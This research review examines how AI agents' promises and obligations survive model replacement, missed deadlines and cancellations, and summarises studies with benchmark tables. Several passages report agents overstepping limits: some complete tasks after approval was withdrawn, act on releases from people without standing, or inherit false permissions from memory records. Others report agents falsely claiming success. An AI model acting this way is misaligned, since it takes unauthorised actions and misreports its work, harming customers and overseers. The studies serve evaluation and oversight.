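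Arbel and colleagues object that human principals may be abroad, insolvent or hard to find, and can't supervise every decision their agents make. This objection is stronger for accidents and fraud than for promises to customers. A customer usually knows which company she is dealing with, and the company can list its open promises before it changes models. For these promises, the better default is to hold the existing company responsible.

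It can still be hard to establish what the company knew. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) cites work by Kolt on how hard it is to determine what an AI agent knows and ought to know. In the billing case, the old model received the tax number but it was never passed to the new one. If the company could use that gap as a defence, every upgrade would make conditions that customers had already met count as unmet.

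### Promises between agents

Holding the company responsible for its agent's promises settles less when one agent makes a promise to another. Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which one agent splits up a user's request and delegates the parts to specialised agents, often built by other companies. She argues that the liability rules now being drafted assume a single agent. Suppose a specialist agent promises a result by noon, and its operator replaces it at eleven. The company that took the user's request may still owe the user an answer. Whether the specialist's operator owes that company anything depends on whether the two firms had agreed to honour promises their agents make during a task.

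A promise between two agents in the same company has no second legal party. When coding agent A promised agent C a search box by minute 45, the company was in effect both debtor and creditor, and it can't sue itself. C's only protection is an internal record that names whoever now has to deliver.

An A-corp would have the same gap. Arbel and colleagues suggest that its managing AI could pay other AIs for their work by letting them spend some of the A-corp's resources on their own goals. If a new manager took over after the work was done and refused to pay, the AI that did it would have no legal claim, because the law wouldn't recognise that AI as a party to anything.

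## Verified completion and missed deadlines in a shared commitment record

Two agents in the same company can't take a broken promise to court, so a promise between them is worth about as much as the company's record of it. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) designed such a record for teams with no central coordinator. Each task one agent asks of another becomes a commitment with its own status. An agent sees only the commitments it is a party to and the links between them.

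Suppose the billing company's support agent asks its invoicing agent to send the customer's corrected invoice by 17:00 on Friday if her tax number arrives by Wednesday. The support agent is the creditor of this internal promise and the invoicing agent is the debtor (Nguyen and colleagues call them the delegator and the delegatee). The record names both agents, the promised outcome, the condition, the timing and the test for completion. It also has a version number, and the terms change only when both agents agree on a new version.

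The creditor also has a duty to monitor the work until the commitment ends and to step in if something goes wrong. If the invoicing agent passes part of the job to a third agent, the invoicing agent becomes the creditor for that part but still owes the support agent the whole invoice.

### Nine statuses and what changes them

| Status | What moves the commitment there | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
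| REQUESTED | The creditor proposes the work | Nobody owes anything yet |
| AGREED | The debtor accepts that version of the proposal | The invoicing agent is bound, but the tax number hasn't arrived |
| DETACHED | Evidence shows that the condition holds | The tax number arrives, so the invoice is due |
| EXECUTING | The debtor reports that it has started | The invoicing agent is drafting the invoice |
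| DISCHARGED | The creditor verifies that the evidence passes the completion test | The mail log shows that the correct invoice reached the customer |
| VIOLATED | The creditor verifies that a due outcome didn't happen or that the debtor broke an agreed limit | The creditor confirms that no invoice went out |
| CANCELLED | The creditor ends the commitment before verified completion | The customer no longer wants the invoice |
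| RELEASED | The creditor frees the debtor without recording a violation | The support agent decides to send the invoice itself |
| EXPIRED | The deadline or validity window ends while the record is unresolved | 17:00 passes and nobody has settled the matter |

By these definitions, the creditor controls every ending except EXPIRED, which depends on the clock. A debtor that gives up can report the problem but can't close the record, whereas in the basic model the debtor can cancel.

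### Evidence that the creditor has to check

When the invoicing agent submits its evidence, the creditor compares it with the completion test before any change of status. If the invoicing agent writes only "sent", the support agent can ask for the mail log, and the record stays at EXECUTING in the meantime. Weak evidence alone is not a violation, because the work may be finished but badly documented, or may need another hour.

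*ADF-EA* (2026) sets a similar standard for an agent's claim that a whole task is complete. Current evidence must cover every goal, no obligation may remain open, and an agent may not claim completion just because it has stopped working. If an operator shuts down an agent halfway through an invoice, the successor should not take the agent's silence to mean that the job is done.

Verification by the creditor guards against the false reports of success that Advani and others measured, but it makes the outcome depend on the creditor checking in time. Suppose the invoice reaches the customer at 16:30 and the support agent doesn't look at the evidence until 17:30. In the basic model, the promise was discharged at 16:30. Under the nine statuses, the record was still unresolved at the 17:00 deadline, so the commitment expired even though the debtor did its work on time.

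A result can stop holding after it has been verified. Nguyen and colleagues don't allow a DISCHARGED commitment to return to EXECUTING, but *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) lets a later event revoke a discharge and requires the effect to still hold at the deadline. Its rule suits a promise to keep a document available until Friday better than a promise to send one.

### Tests of the mechanism

Nguyen and colleagues compared their mechanism with ten other ways of organising a team, using 16 agents and either Qwen3-4B or GPT-5.4. The most relevant tests were Claw-Eval, with 300 tasks that include controlled failures, and Claw-Eval-Live, with 105 workplace tasks. They divided the tools at random among the agents, so no agent could finish a task alone.

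On Claw-Eval, the mechanism scored 63.0 with Qwen3-4B, against 44.3 for the best alternative, and 72.8 with GPT-5.4, against 66.5. On Claw-Eval-Live, it led by 1.9 points with Qwen3-4B and 7.5 with GPT-5.4. All scores are averages over three runs, and the 1.9-point lead is small enough to be chance. On mathematics and programming problems that didn't require agents to cooperate, GPT-5.4 teams tied for the best result on one test and came 1.5 points behind on the other.

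They also measured how agents responded when a tool or service returned an error. These are the results on Claw-Eval with GPT-5.4, in per cent:

| Method | Errors reported | Errors followed by a change of action | Changes that solved the problem | Task completion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues' mechanism | 100.0 | 99.0 | 67.0 | 65.4 | 82.8 |
| AgentVerse | 95.8 | 95.7 | 40.6 | 58.4 | 72.6 |
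| GPTSwarm | 95.2 | 95.0 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 65.1 |
| AutoGen | 73.7 | 71.4 | 64.3 | 42.8 | 63.0 |

Most of these methods detected errors. They differed much more in whether they did anything useful about them. Each method encountered its own set of errors, so the percentages don't compare responses to the same problems. Nguyen and colleagues report that the average in the last column rises with the task score, partly because completion counts towards both.

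Removing the statuses cut the task score from 72.8 to 56.6. It also cut the average in the last column from 82.8 to 47.8, more than removing any other single part did. Removing the creditor's explicit duties cut the task score to 60.4. A record of who owes what therefore seems to help a team finish its work.

The quality of the checking is less certain. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 used the monitoring part of the mechanism to diagnose failed runs. It scored 66.3 out of 100 for identifying the agent responsible and 23.9 for identifying the type of error or step in the benchmark's "error" category. A creditor may therefore know that an invoice is missing but not what went wrong.

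None of these tests shows what happens when an agent is replaced or misses a deadline. Nguyen and colleagues compared teams of 1 to 16 agents but never replaced an agent during a task, and they don't report how many commitments ended in each status.

### Two meanings of "expired"

In Chopra and Singh's account, a commitment expires only if its condition isn't met in time. If the condition is met but the promise isn't kept by its deadline, the commitment is violated. Nguyen and colleagues use the status EXPIRED for both cases if nobody has resolved the record, and also for a request that the other agent never answered.

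The rules don't make clear how a missed deadline could become a violation. Until 17:00 the invoice isn't late, so the support agent can't verify a miss. At 17:00 the unresolved record becomes EXPIRED. The two rules fit together best if the validity window runs past the deadline, for example until 09:00 on Monday, which would give the support agent time to investigate. But the rule lists the deadline and the window as alternatives, and doesn't require the window to end later.

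The cautious label is defensible when messages can get lost, because a missing confirmation doesn't prove that the work wasn't done, and calling the promise violated could blame an agent that kept it. But the label then covers very different outcomes. Suppose a team makes 100 promises. The creditors verify 70 as complete, 10 never fall due because their conditions fail, and 20 fall due but are unresolved at the deadline. Assume that the debtors did none of those 20.

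| Way of counting failures | Calculation | Failure rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model: violated, out of promises that fell due | 20 of 90 | 22.2 |
| VIOLATED, out of VIOLATED and DISCHARGED, if creditors verify no misses | 0 of 70 | 0 |
| The same, if creditors verify half of the misses | 10 of 80 | 12.5 |
| Every EXPIRED record counts as a failure | 30 of 100 | 30 |

The agents behaved identically in all four rows. In the second and third rows, the failure rate depends on how many misses the creditors investigate, so a careless creditor makes its team look more reliable. Replacing creditors could have the same effect, since a new support agent that doesn't know about an invoice won't check whether it went out. If recorded violations fell as turnover rose, an operator might wrongly conclude that the agents had become more reliable.

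The accuracy of the basic model's figure also depends on the accuracy of its record of events. If 6 of the 20 debtors had delivered on time without anyone checking, the true failure rate would be 14 of 90, or 15.6 per cent. An operator could avoid most of this confusion by storing the status each record had just before it expired. A promise that went from AGREED to EXPIRED never fell due, while one that went from EXECUTING to EXPIRED needs investigation.

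### A timeout that keeps the case open

Banks have a practical reason not to let a record lapse, because money may still be at risk. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, 2026) sets out rules for payments that an AI agent assesses and the bank then books. The paper uses "commitment" to mean the booking, not a promise. If the agent's authority is withdrawn between the assessment and the booking, the bank puts the payment on hold.

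Each hold names a responsible role and its replacement, the next action allowed, and deadlines for reviewing the case and updating the customer. If a deadline passes, the case escalates, but this doesn't authorise anyone to release the payment, and the exposure (the loss the bank could still face) remains. If the bank can't tell whether a payment went out, it keeps the exposure on its books until it finds out.

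In Nguyen and colleagues' design, the creditor's duty to monitor lasts only until the commitment terminates, so apparently nobody is responsible for the missing invoice once the record is marked EXPIRED. Under the bank's rule, expiry gives somebody else a reason to act. A similar rule would help with the invoice promise, escalating the missing invoice to a named person in accounts at 17:00.

Kurz and colleagues tested the check on authority but not these rules for holds, which they refined after 15 people answered a survey. In 144 constructed histories, their reference program blocked 123 payments. A program that relied on the earlier state released 23 of those, while two programs that checked the current state released none. They acknowledge that a bank could avoid every invalid payment by holding everything, which would leave its customers waiting indefinitely. Naming a person to resolve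 a case doesn't guarantee that the person will resolve it.

### Duties that outlast permission

Companies normally revoke an old agent's permissions when they replace it. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Testing Agentic Service Systems* that revocation stops new uses of the agent's authority, but a purchase or promise that has already been accepted still stands. Moving a role to different software doesn't automatically transfer the role's authority or obligations. In *DelegateEval*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to an engineer whose agent serves outside clients. She may narrow the services it offers in future, but she must meet the delivery terms already confirmed with a client or change them by agreement.

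Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with two invented travel bookings that end with the same itinerary at the same price. In one, the travel agent copies its task state to replacement software, leaves the old software's authority in place, and marks the trip "complete" while an obligation is still open. Under the paper's rules, such a case may end but may not be labeled fulfilled. Both bookings are test designs, not experimental results.

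A successor can also have the opposite problem, an open obligation with no current permission to fulfil it. Suppose the finance department approved the corrected invoice on Wednesday and withdrew its approval on Friday morning. The old agent's notes still contain the approval. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested what agents do in such cases. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through each task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The table shows how often each model nevertheless completed the task without authority:

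| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter blocked the other runs. A timely notice worked well for the three strongest models. The status tool helped only when the model used it, and only GPT-5.6 Sol used it regularly, in 34 of 36 runs. In the runs without a signal, the agents could not have detected some changes, but their ordinary tools could have revealed 14 others. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in 8 of those 14 cases.

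A successor that reads an old approval in its predecessor's notes is in much the same position as Santos-Grueiro's agents that get no signal, although he didn't replace any agents. He proposes that the service carrying out the action check permission when it acts. If a different service controls the approval, that service can issue a grant that works once, for one exact action, until a set time. The company could issue such a grant for this invoice to this customer. The weakness is that the grant remains usable until it expires, even if finance changes its mind.

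### One hour before the deadline and one hour after

Suppose the tax number arrived on Tuesday and the company replaces the invoicing agent on Friday, at either 16:00 or 18:00. In both cases, the old agent had not sent the invoice, as far as the record shows.

| Rule | Successor arrives at 16:00 | Successor arrives at 18:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model, with the company as debtor | The company owes the invoice and the successor has an hour to send it | The promise has been violated since 17:00, and any agreed remedy may be due |
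| Nguyen and colleagues | The commitment is open, but its record names the old agent | The record is closed, and work resumes under a new commitment |
| Kurz and colleagues, applied to the invoice | A named role must resolve the case, and sending requires current authority | The case has escalated, and sending still requires current authority |
| Wang and colleagues | The obligation stands, but the old agent's authority doesn't pass automatically | The obligation still needs fulfilment, a remedy or an agreed change |

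The successor that arrives at 16:00 has less than an hour to find out whether its predecessor already sent the invoice, confirm that finance's approval still holds, send the invoice if needed, and submit the evidence. If the support agent needs 20 minutes to verify that evidence, the successor must submit it by 16:40 for the commitment to count as DISCHARGED.

A successor may also need a new agreement before it takes over a commitment. In Nguyen and colleagues' protocol, the parties can revise the outcome and the terms, but the revision procedure has no explicit provision for changing the debtor. If the successor has a new identifier, the support agent would presumably have to end the old commitment and propose another, which the successor could decline. If the successor keeps the old identifier, the record needs no change, but somebody still has to tell the successor about the commitment.

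If an hour is too short, the successor should ask for an extension immediately. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) describes an application process in which an applicant can prevent automatic expiry by sending the missing medical information or requesting an extension before the deadline. Once the software has recorded the expiry, the applicant can no longer do either.

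At 18:00, the deadline has passed, but the customer may still need her invoice. The successor should check the mail log, because its predecessor might have sent the invoice at 16:59 without reporting it. It should also check whether the tax number ever arrived, because the label EXPIRED doesn't show this. If the invoice is still unsent, the support agent can open a new commitment with a new deadline. A report on the team's reliability should then count both the original miss and the later delivery, so that replacing an agent doesn't erase the failure.

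### Whether a replacement should pause the clock

The argument for a pause is that a deadline is set to allow a certain amount of working time, and a successor loses some of it through no fault of its own. A hurried successor is also more likely to skip the checks that prevent a duplicate invoice. Some software already allows for interruptions. Kubeflow's guide *Configure TrainJob Lifecycle* says that the timer for a suspended model-training job restarts from zero when the job resumes.

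Strict deadlines can even put the blame on honest agents. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026), a missed deadline starts an audit of the chain of agents that handled the task. The auditor finds the last verified handover and concludes that the sender or the intended receiver is malicious. The proof assumes that an honest receiver always responds in time. If an operator replaced an honest receiver before it could respond, that assumption would fail, and the auditor could conclude that the sender or the receiver is malicious when neither is.

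The argument against a pause is that the creditor's need hasn't changed. The customer wanted her invoice by Friday, perhaps because her own tax return was due, and she had no say in the company's choice of model. The debtor usually decides when to replace an agent, so an automatic allowance would let it extend its own deadlines. If every replacement restarted a five-day clock, a company that replaced its agent every four days would never miss a deadline. A true pause would add only the length of each handoff, but the customer still wouldn't know when to expect her invoice. Software that restarts the timer after a suspension may still give a new worker no extra time. Kubeflow models its time limit on that of Kubernetes, a system that runs software across groups of machines. According to the Kubernetes documentation, as quoted in a KodeKloud forum post, that limit applies to the whole job,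 however many worker processes the system creates.

Replacing an agent should not change the deadline for a promise to a customer. If the company needs more time, it can ask her before the deadline. *Beyond Corrected Memory* sensibly requires that policy permit such a deferral and that the deferral name an owner, a condition and a later deadline. An automatic extension is easier to justify when the creditor caused the replacement, for example when a lead agent moves a worker to another job and then waits for the worker's unfinished module.

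Replacing the creditor calls for a different allowance. Suppose the invoicing agent sends the invoice and submits good evidence at 16:50, and the company replaces the support agent at 16:55. The debtor has finished the work on time, so the new support agent should get extra time to verify the evidence, and the record should not expire in the meantime. This requires separate deadlines for doing the work and for checking it. The invoice would still be due at 17:00, but the check could wait until Monday.

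## Who may release an agent from a promise

The customer can give the agent more time to keep its promise or release it from the promise entirely. But in a group chat, anyone can type "don't bother", and the agent has to work out whether that person is entitled to release it.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, by Wei, Shen and colleagues, uses the term "standing" for the right to release an agent from a promise. The creditor has standing, as in Singh's account, and so does anyone the creditor has named to decide or the operator's policy authorises. Standing applies to a particular promise and doesn't depend on seniority. If the agent has promised Alice a room, her manager can't release the agent by default, but a junior colleague can if Alice has asked him to decide.

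Much other work on agents with several users ranks the users, or their instructions, and has the agent follow the higher-ranked one. This matches how many offices work, where a manager may redirect a shared assistant. Wei and colleagues accept that without a written policy there is no single right answer when a manager cancels, and they leave most of those cases out of their scores.

Letting the operator's policy decide who may release an agent from a promise works when the creditor and the manager both belong to the operator's organisation. It works badly for the billing customer, because the company is the debtor and could use its own policy to release itself from any promise it regretted.

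### A promise in a group chat

Each test is a scripted channel in a company workspace. Alice asks the assistant to do something once a condition holds, and the assistant promises to do it, in words the researchers wrote in advance. Unlike the empty promises that Tang and colleagues studied, these are all promises the assistant has the tools to keep. After some unrelated chatter, somebody cancels the request. It may be Alice, a delegate she has named, another colleague, her manager or a bot. After a gap of either one or twenty steps, the channel receives an automatic notice that the condition holds.

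A speaker may cancel the promise outright or only hint at cancelling it. If a colleague reports that Alice has changed her mind, the agent should ask her, and if he claims that the action is impossible, the agent should check. In one version, Alice cancels the promise and a colleague then tells the agent to go ahead after all. The colleague can't reinstate the promise, because that would undo Alice's release. If the agent asks Alice, she answers truthfully.

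The eight types of promise were booking a room, emailing a report, placing an order, deploying a service, sending a client an invitation, archiving a folder, rerunning a data pipeline and posting an announcement. The researchers used the first two to tune their prompts and took their results from the other six. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, each in 1,080 episodes, half of which included a written policy on who may cancel.

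### Two opposite errors

An agent can carry out a promise after a valid release, or drop one on the word of somebody without standing. An agent that ignored every cancellation would never make the second mistake, and one that obeyed every cancellation would never make the first, so a test has to count both. These are the rates in per cent:

| Model | Carried out after a valid release, no policy | The same, with policy | Dropped on the word of someone without standing, no policy | The same, with policy | Dropped when nobody had cancelled, no policy |
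|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 62 | 18 | 13 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53 | 43 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 25 | 61 | 56 | 64 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21 | 49 | 58 | 24 | 36 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 8 | 64 | 21 | 31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 0 | 28 | 1 | 17 |

The wrongful-drop columns count only runs where the agent didn't ask Alice first. The last column shows how often the agent failed to keep a promise when nobody had said anything, because a forgotten promise looks the same as a dropped one. Llama failed about as often in those runs, so it was mostly forgetting. Sol's 17 per cent comes entirely from the announcement, because Alice's request left out the text to post and Sol asked for it instead of posting.

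Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged Alice's cancellation, then carried out the task anyway when the notice arrived a few turns later. The larger models adhered to cancellations, but often without regard to who had made them. Without a policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise after a colleague's outright cancellation in 89 per cent of runs, and Sol did so in 83 per cent. Sol was more careful when a cancellation was only hinted at or came from a bot, and usually asked Alice. But it deferred to rank when it should have asked her, consulting her after 89 per cent of second-hand reports from a colleague and none from her manager.

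The two Qwen models have nearly opposite faults. If an operator upgraded from the smaller to the larger while a promise was outstanding, Alice would presumably have to worry about a different mistake. The larger model also ran at lower numerical precision and on a different server, so size may not fully explain the difference. Letting Qwen3.5-9B reason before each reply had a similar effect to switching to the larger model. It carried out released promises in 33 per cent of runs instead of 67, but its rate of wrongful drops, after subtracting the rate of forgetting, rose from 9 to 23 per cent.

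When a colleague told the agent to go ahead after Alice had released it from the promise, five models acted on his word in 67 to 100 per cent of runs without a policy, and Sol did so in 8 per cent. In 83 per cent of these runs, Qwen3.5-9B acted before the condition was met, so a bystander had overridden both Alice's release and her original terms.

### What stating the rule changes

Under the one-paragraph written policy, only the person who made a request, or someone that person has named, may cancel it. A manager has no automatic authority to cancel a subordinate's request. If someone without that authority tries to cancel a request, the agent should check with the requester.

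The policy helped most with the larger models' deference. Qwen3.8-27B's wrongful drops fell from 64 to 21 per cent and Sol's from 28 to 1. The share of episodes that Sol handled entirely correctly, including telling Alice when a delegate had cancelled, rose from 50 to 81 per cent. The policy did much less to stop the smaller models from carrying out released promises, and GPT-6-Luna carried them out more than twice as often with the policy as without it. Gemma sometimes carried out a promise even after asking Alice and hearing that she no longer wanted it done.

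To find out what information the models lacked, Wei and colleagues removed the policy and showed them an accurate record of the promise after every message. A record that named the creditor but had no status line reduced wrongful drops. However, three models carried out released promises more often (Gemma went from 53 to 74 per cent), because the record still listed the promise as open and owed to Alice after she had cancelled it. Adding a status line reduced Gemma's rate to 32 per cent and GPT-6-Luna's to 3, but didn't improve Llama's. A successor that received a list of its predecessor's promises without their status could easily carry out one that had been released.

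### A ledger the agent writes for itself

Outside an experiment, nobody supplies a perfect record, so the researchers had the agents keep their own. One tool added a promise and the person it was owed to. Another changed a promise's status to open, released, done or on hold, with optional fields for a note and for who caused the change. The researchers instructed each agent to record every promise and every change, but didn't mention who may release a promise. Each agent saw its record after every new message. The researchers left out Sol, which never carried out a released promise.

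| Model | Carried out after a valid release, no ledger | With ledger | False releases recorded, ledger alone | Ledger and policy | All correct, policy alone | Ledger alone | Ledger and policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 6 | 67 | 46 | 44 | 33 | 48 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53 | 4 | 84 | 14 | 59 | 35 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 24 | 85 | 68 | 35 | 27 | 40 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 49 | 43 | 83 |
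| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 0 | 77 | 1 | 63 | 39 | 73 |

All figures are percentages, and the first two columns are for runs without the policy. With the ledger, four of the five models almost entirely stopped carrying out promises they had been released from. Llama recorded 97 per cent of valid releases but then largely ignored its own entries.

The ledger alone did not enable the agents to tell who could release them from a promise. Without the policy, they recorded a release in 42 to 85 per cent of the runs in which somebody without standing had spoken, and then acted on those entries. After subtracting forgetting, Gemma's wrongful drops rose from 11 to 55 per cent and Qwen3.5-9B's from 9 to 67. Gemma handled about as many episodes correctly with the ledger alone (35 per cent) as with neither ledger nor policy (36), because wrongful drops had replaced forgetting.

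Adding the policy nearly eliminated false releases for GPT-6-Luna and Qwen3.8-27B, but the rate was still 46 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B and 68 per cent for Llama. All five models did better with both than with the policy alone, but only GPT-6-Luna's gain, from 49 to 83 per cent, had non-overlapping confidence intervals.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, also compared a ledger the agent wrote with an accurate checklist it only read. They gave Qwen3-235B simulated projects in which users cancelled some steps and mentioned finished ones again. With its own unchecked ledger, the model completed 70 and 79 per cent of projects without an error in two settings, compared with 55 and 59 per cent with the checklist. Even with its own ledger, it repeated finished steps 21 to 27 times in every 128 projects. They suggest that a model is more strongly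 influenced by what it writes down than by what it reads.

The group chat results support the same conclusion. Gemma still carried out 32 per cent of released promises when given an accurate record with a status line, but only 4 per cent when it kept its own ledger. Some of that difference may be because the ledger made Gemma more willing to drop promises in general. But if writing the ledger itself does help an agent, a successor starts at a disadvantage, because it reads a ledger that another agent wrote.

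### What a successor would need from the ledger

The same agent runs throughout every episode and can see the whole conversation. These results therefore don't show what a successor would do with the ledger, so what follows is inference.

Suppose Alice asks an agent to order twelve monitor arms once the supplier's quote arrives, and the agent agrees. Bob then tells the agent not to bother, and it marks the promise as released. The company replaces the agent on Wednesday, and the quote arrives on Thursday. The order is now due, because Bob had no authority to release the agent from its promise to Alice. But the successor sees only that the promise is marked "released", so it orders nothing. The old agent still had Bob's message in its conversation and might have reconsidered.

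| What the successor has to know | What the agents' ledger holds | Use in Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| The creditor | A required field | The successor knows whom to ask |
| The action and its condition | Free text in the old agent's words | It recognises the quote as the trigger |
| The status | A required field | It knows whether anything is owed |
| Who changed the status | An optional field | It sees Bob's name and not Alice's |
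| By what right | No field, only the optional note | It can tell whether Alice had named Bob |
| The message behind the change | No field | It can check what Bob said |

The closest evidence on inheriting a false entry concerns permissions, not promises. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) had one model keep a running record of who was allowed to do what, and a second model act on that record without seeing the history. When the first model updated structured records piece by piece, the records wrongly showed permission for up to 45.4 per cent of unauthorised requests. The second model acted on such an entry in 99 per cent of trials. When the researchers corrected the record and changed nothing else, it carried out the unauthorised request in 1 of 390 trials. Using a different second model made almost no difference, so a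 company probably can't protect Alice just by choosing a better successor.

A link to Bob's message would help only if the successor opened it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six inherited notes, each linked to its source, and let them check two of the sources. One note ruled out an option for a reason that a newer record had withdrawn. Agents checked that note's source in about one episode in five and followed the outdated note in about three in four. When shown the newer record, they nearly always followed it. An entry marked "released" looks just as settled, and a successor with forty inherited entries is unlikely to question it.

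Software could flag every release where the person named as responsible isn't the creditor and no delegation is on record. This would catch Bob, but not if he said that Alice had changed her mind and the agent wrote "released by Alice". The software should flag the entry without changing its status. When Cerruti and colleagues deleted every permission whose source wasn't entitled to grant it, unauthorised actions fell from 23.5 to 7.3 per cent, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1 to 53.2 per cent, because many valid permissions also cited a colleague.

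If the company keeps the chat, it could rebuild the ledger from the full history when it replaces the agent. In Cerruti and colleagues' tests, rebuilding the record after every three blocks of history cut unauthorised actions from 27.7 to 4.3 per cent without blocking more legitimate ones. Handing over the old agent's whole conversation instead may be less reliable. Hu's *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) found that inheriting a parent agent's full context harmed some smaller models, because a sub-agent may act on a conclusion the parent has since abandoned, even when the context also contains the right answer.

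A correct entry also has to reach the successor intact. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five memory systems for agents and found none that enforced revocation in every case. Some never recorded the revocation, and others recorded it but still returned the revoked fact. If a ledger failed in these ways, the successor might order monitor arms that Alice herself had cancelled. Having the runtime enforce the ledger would prevent that order, but it would also make false entries more harmful. Zhang and colleagues tested a gate that blocks any action the record rules out, and a single step wrongly marked as done was enough to spoil a project. If Bob's release were in the ledger, such a gate would presumably stop the successor from ordering the arms.

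If an entry is in doubt, the successor can ask Alice. In the experiment she always answered at once, but a real person may be away. If Alice hasn't replied when the quote arrives, the successor still owes her the order, because nobody entitled to release it from that promise has done so.
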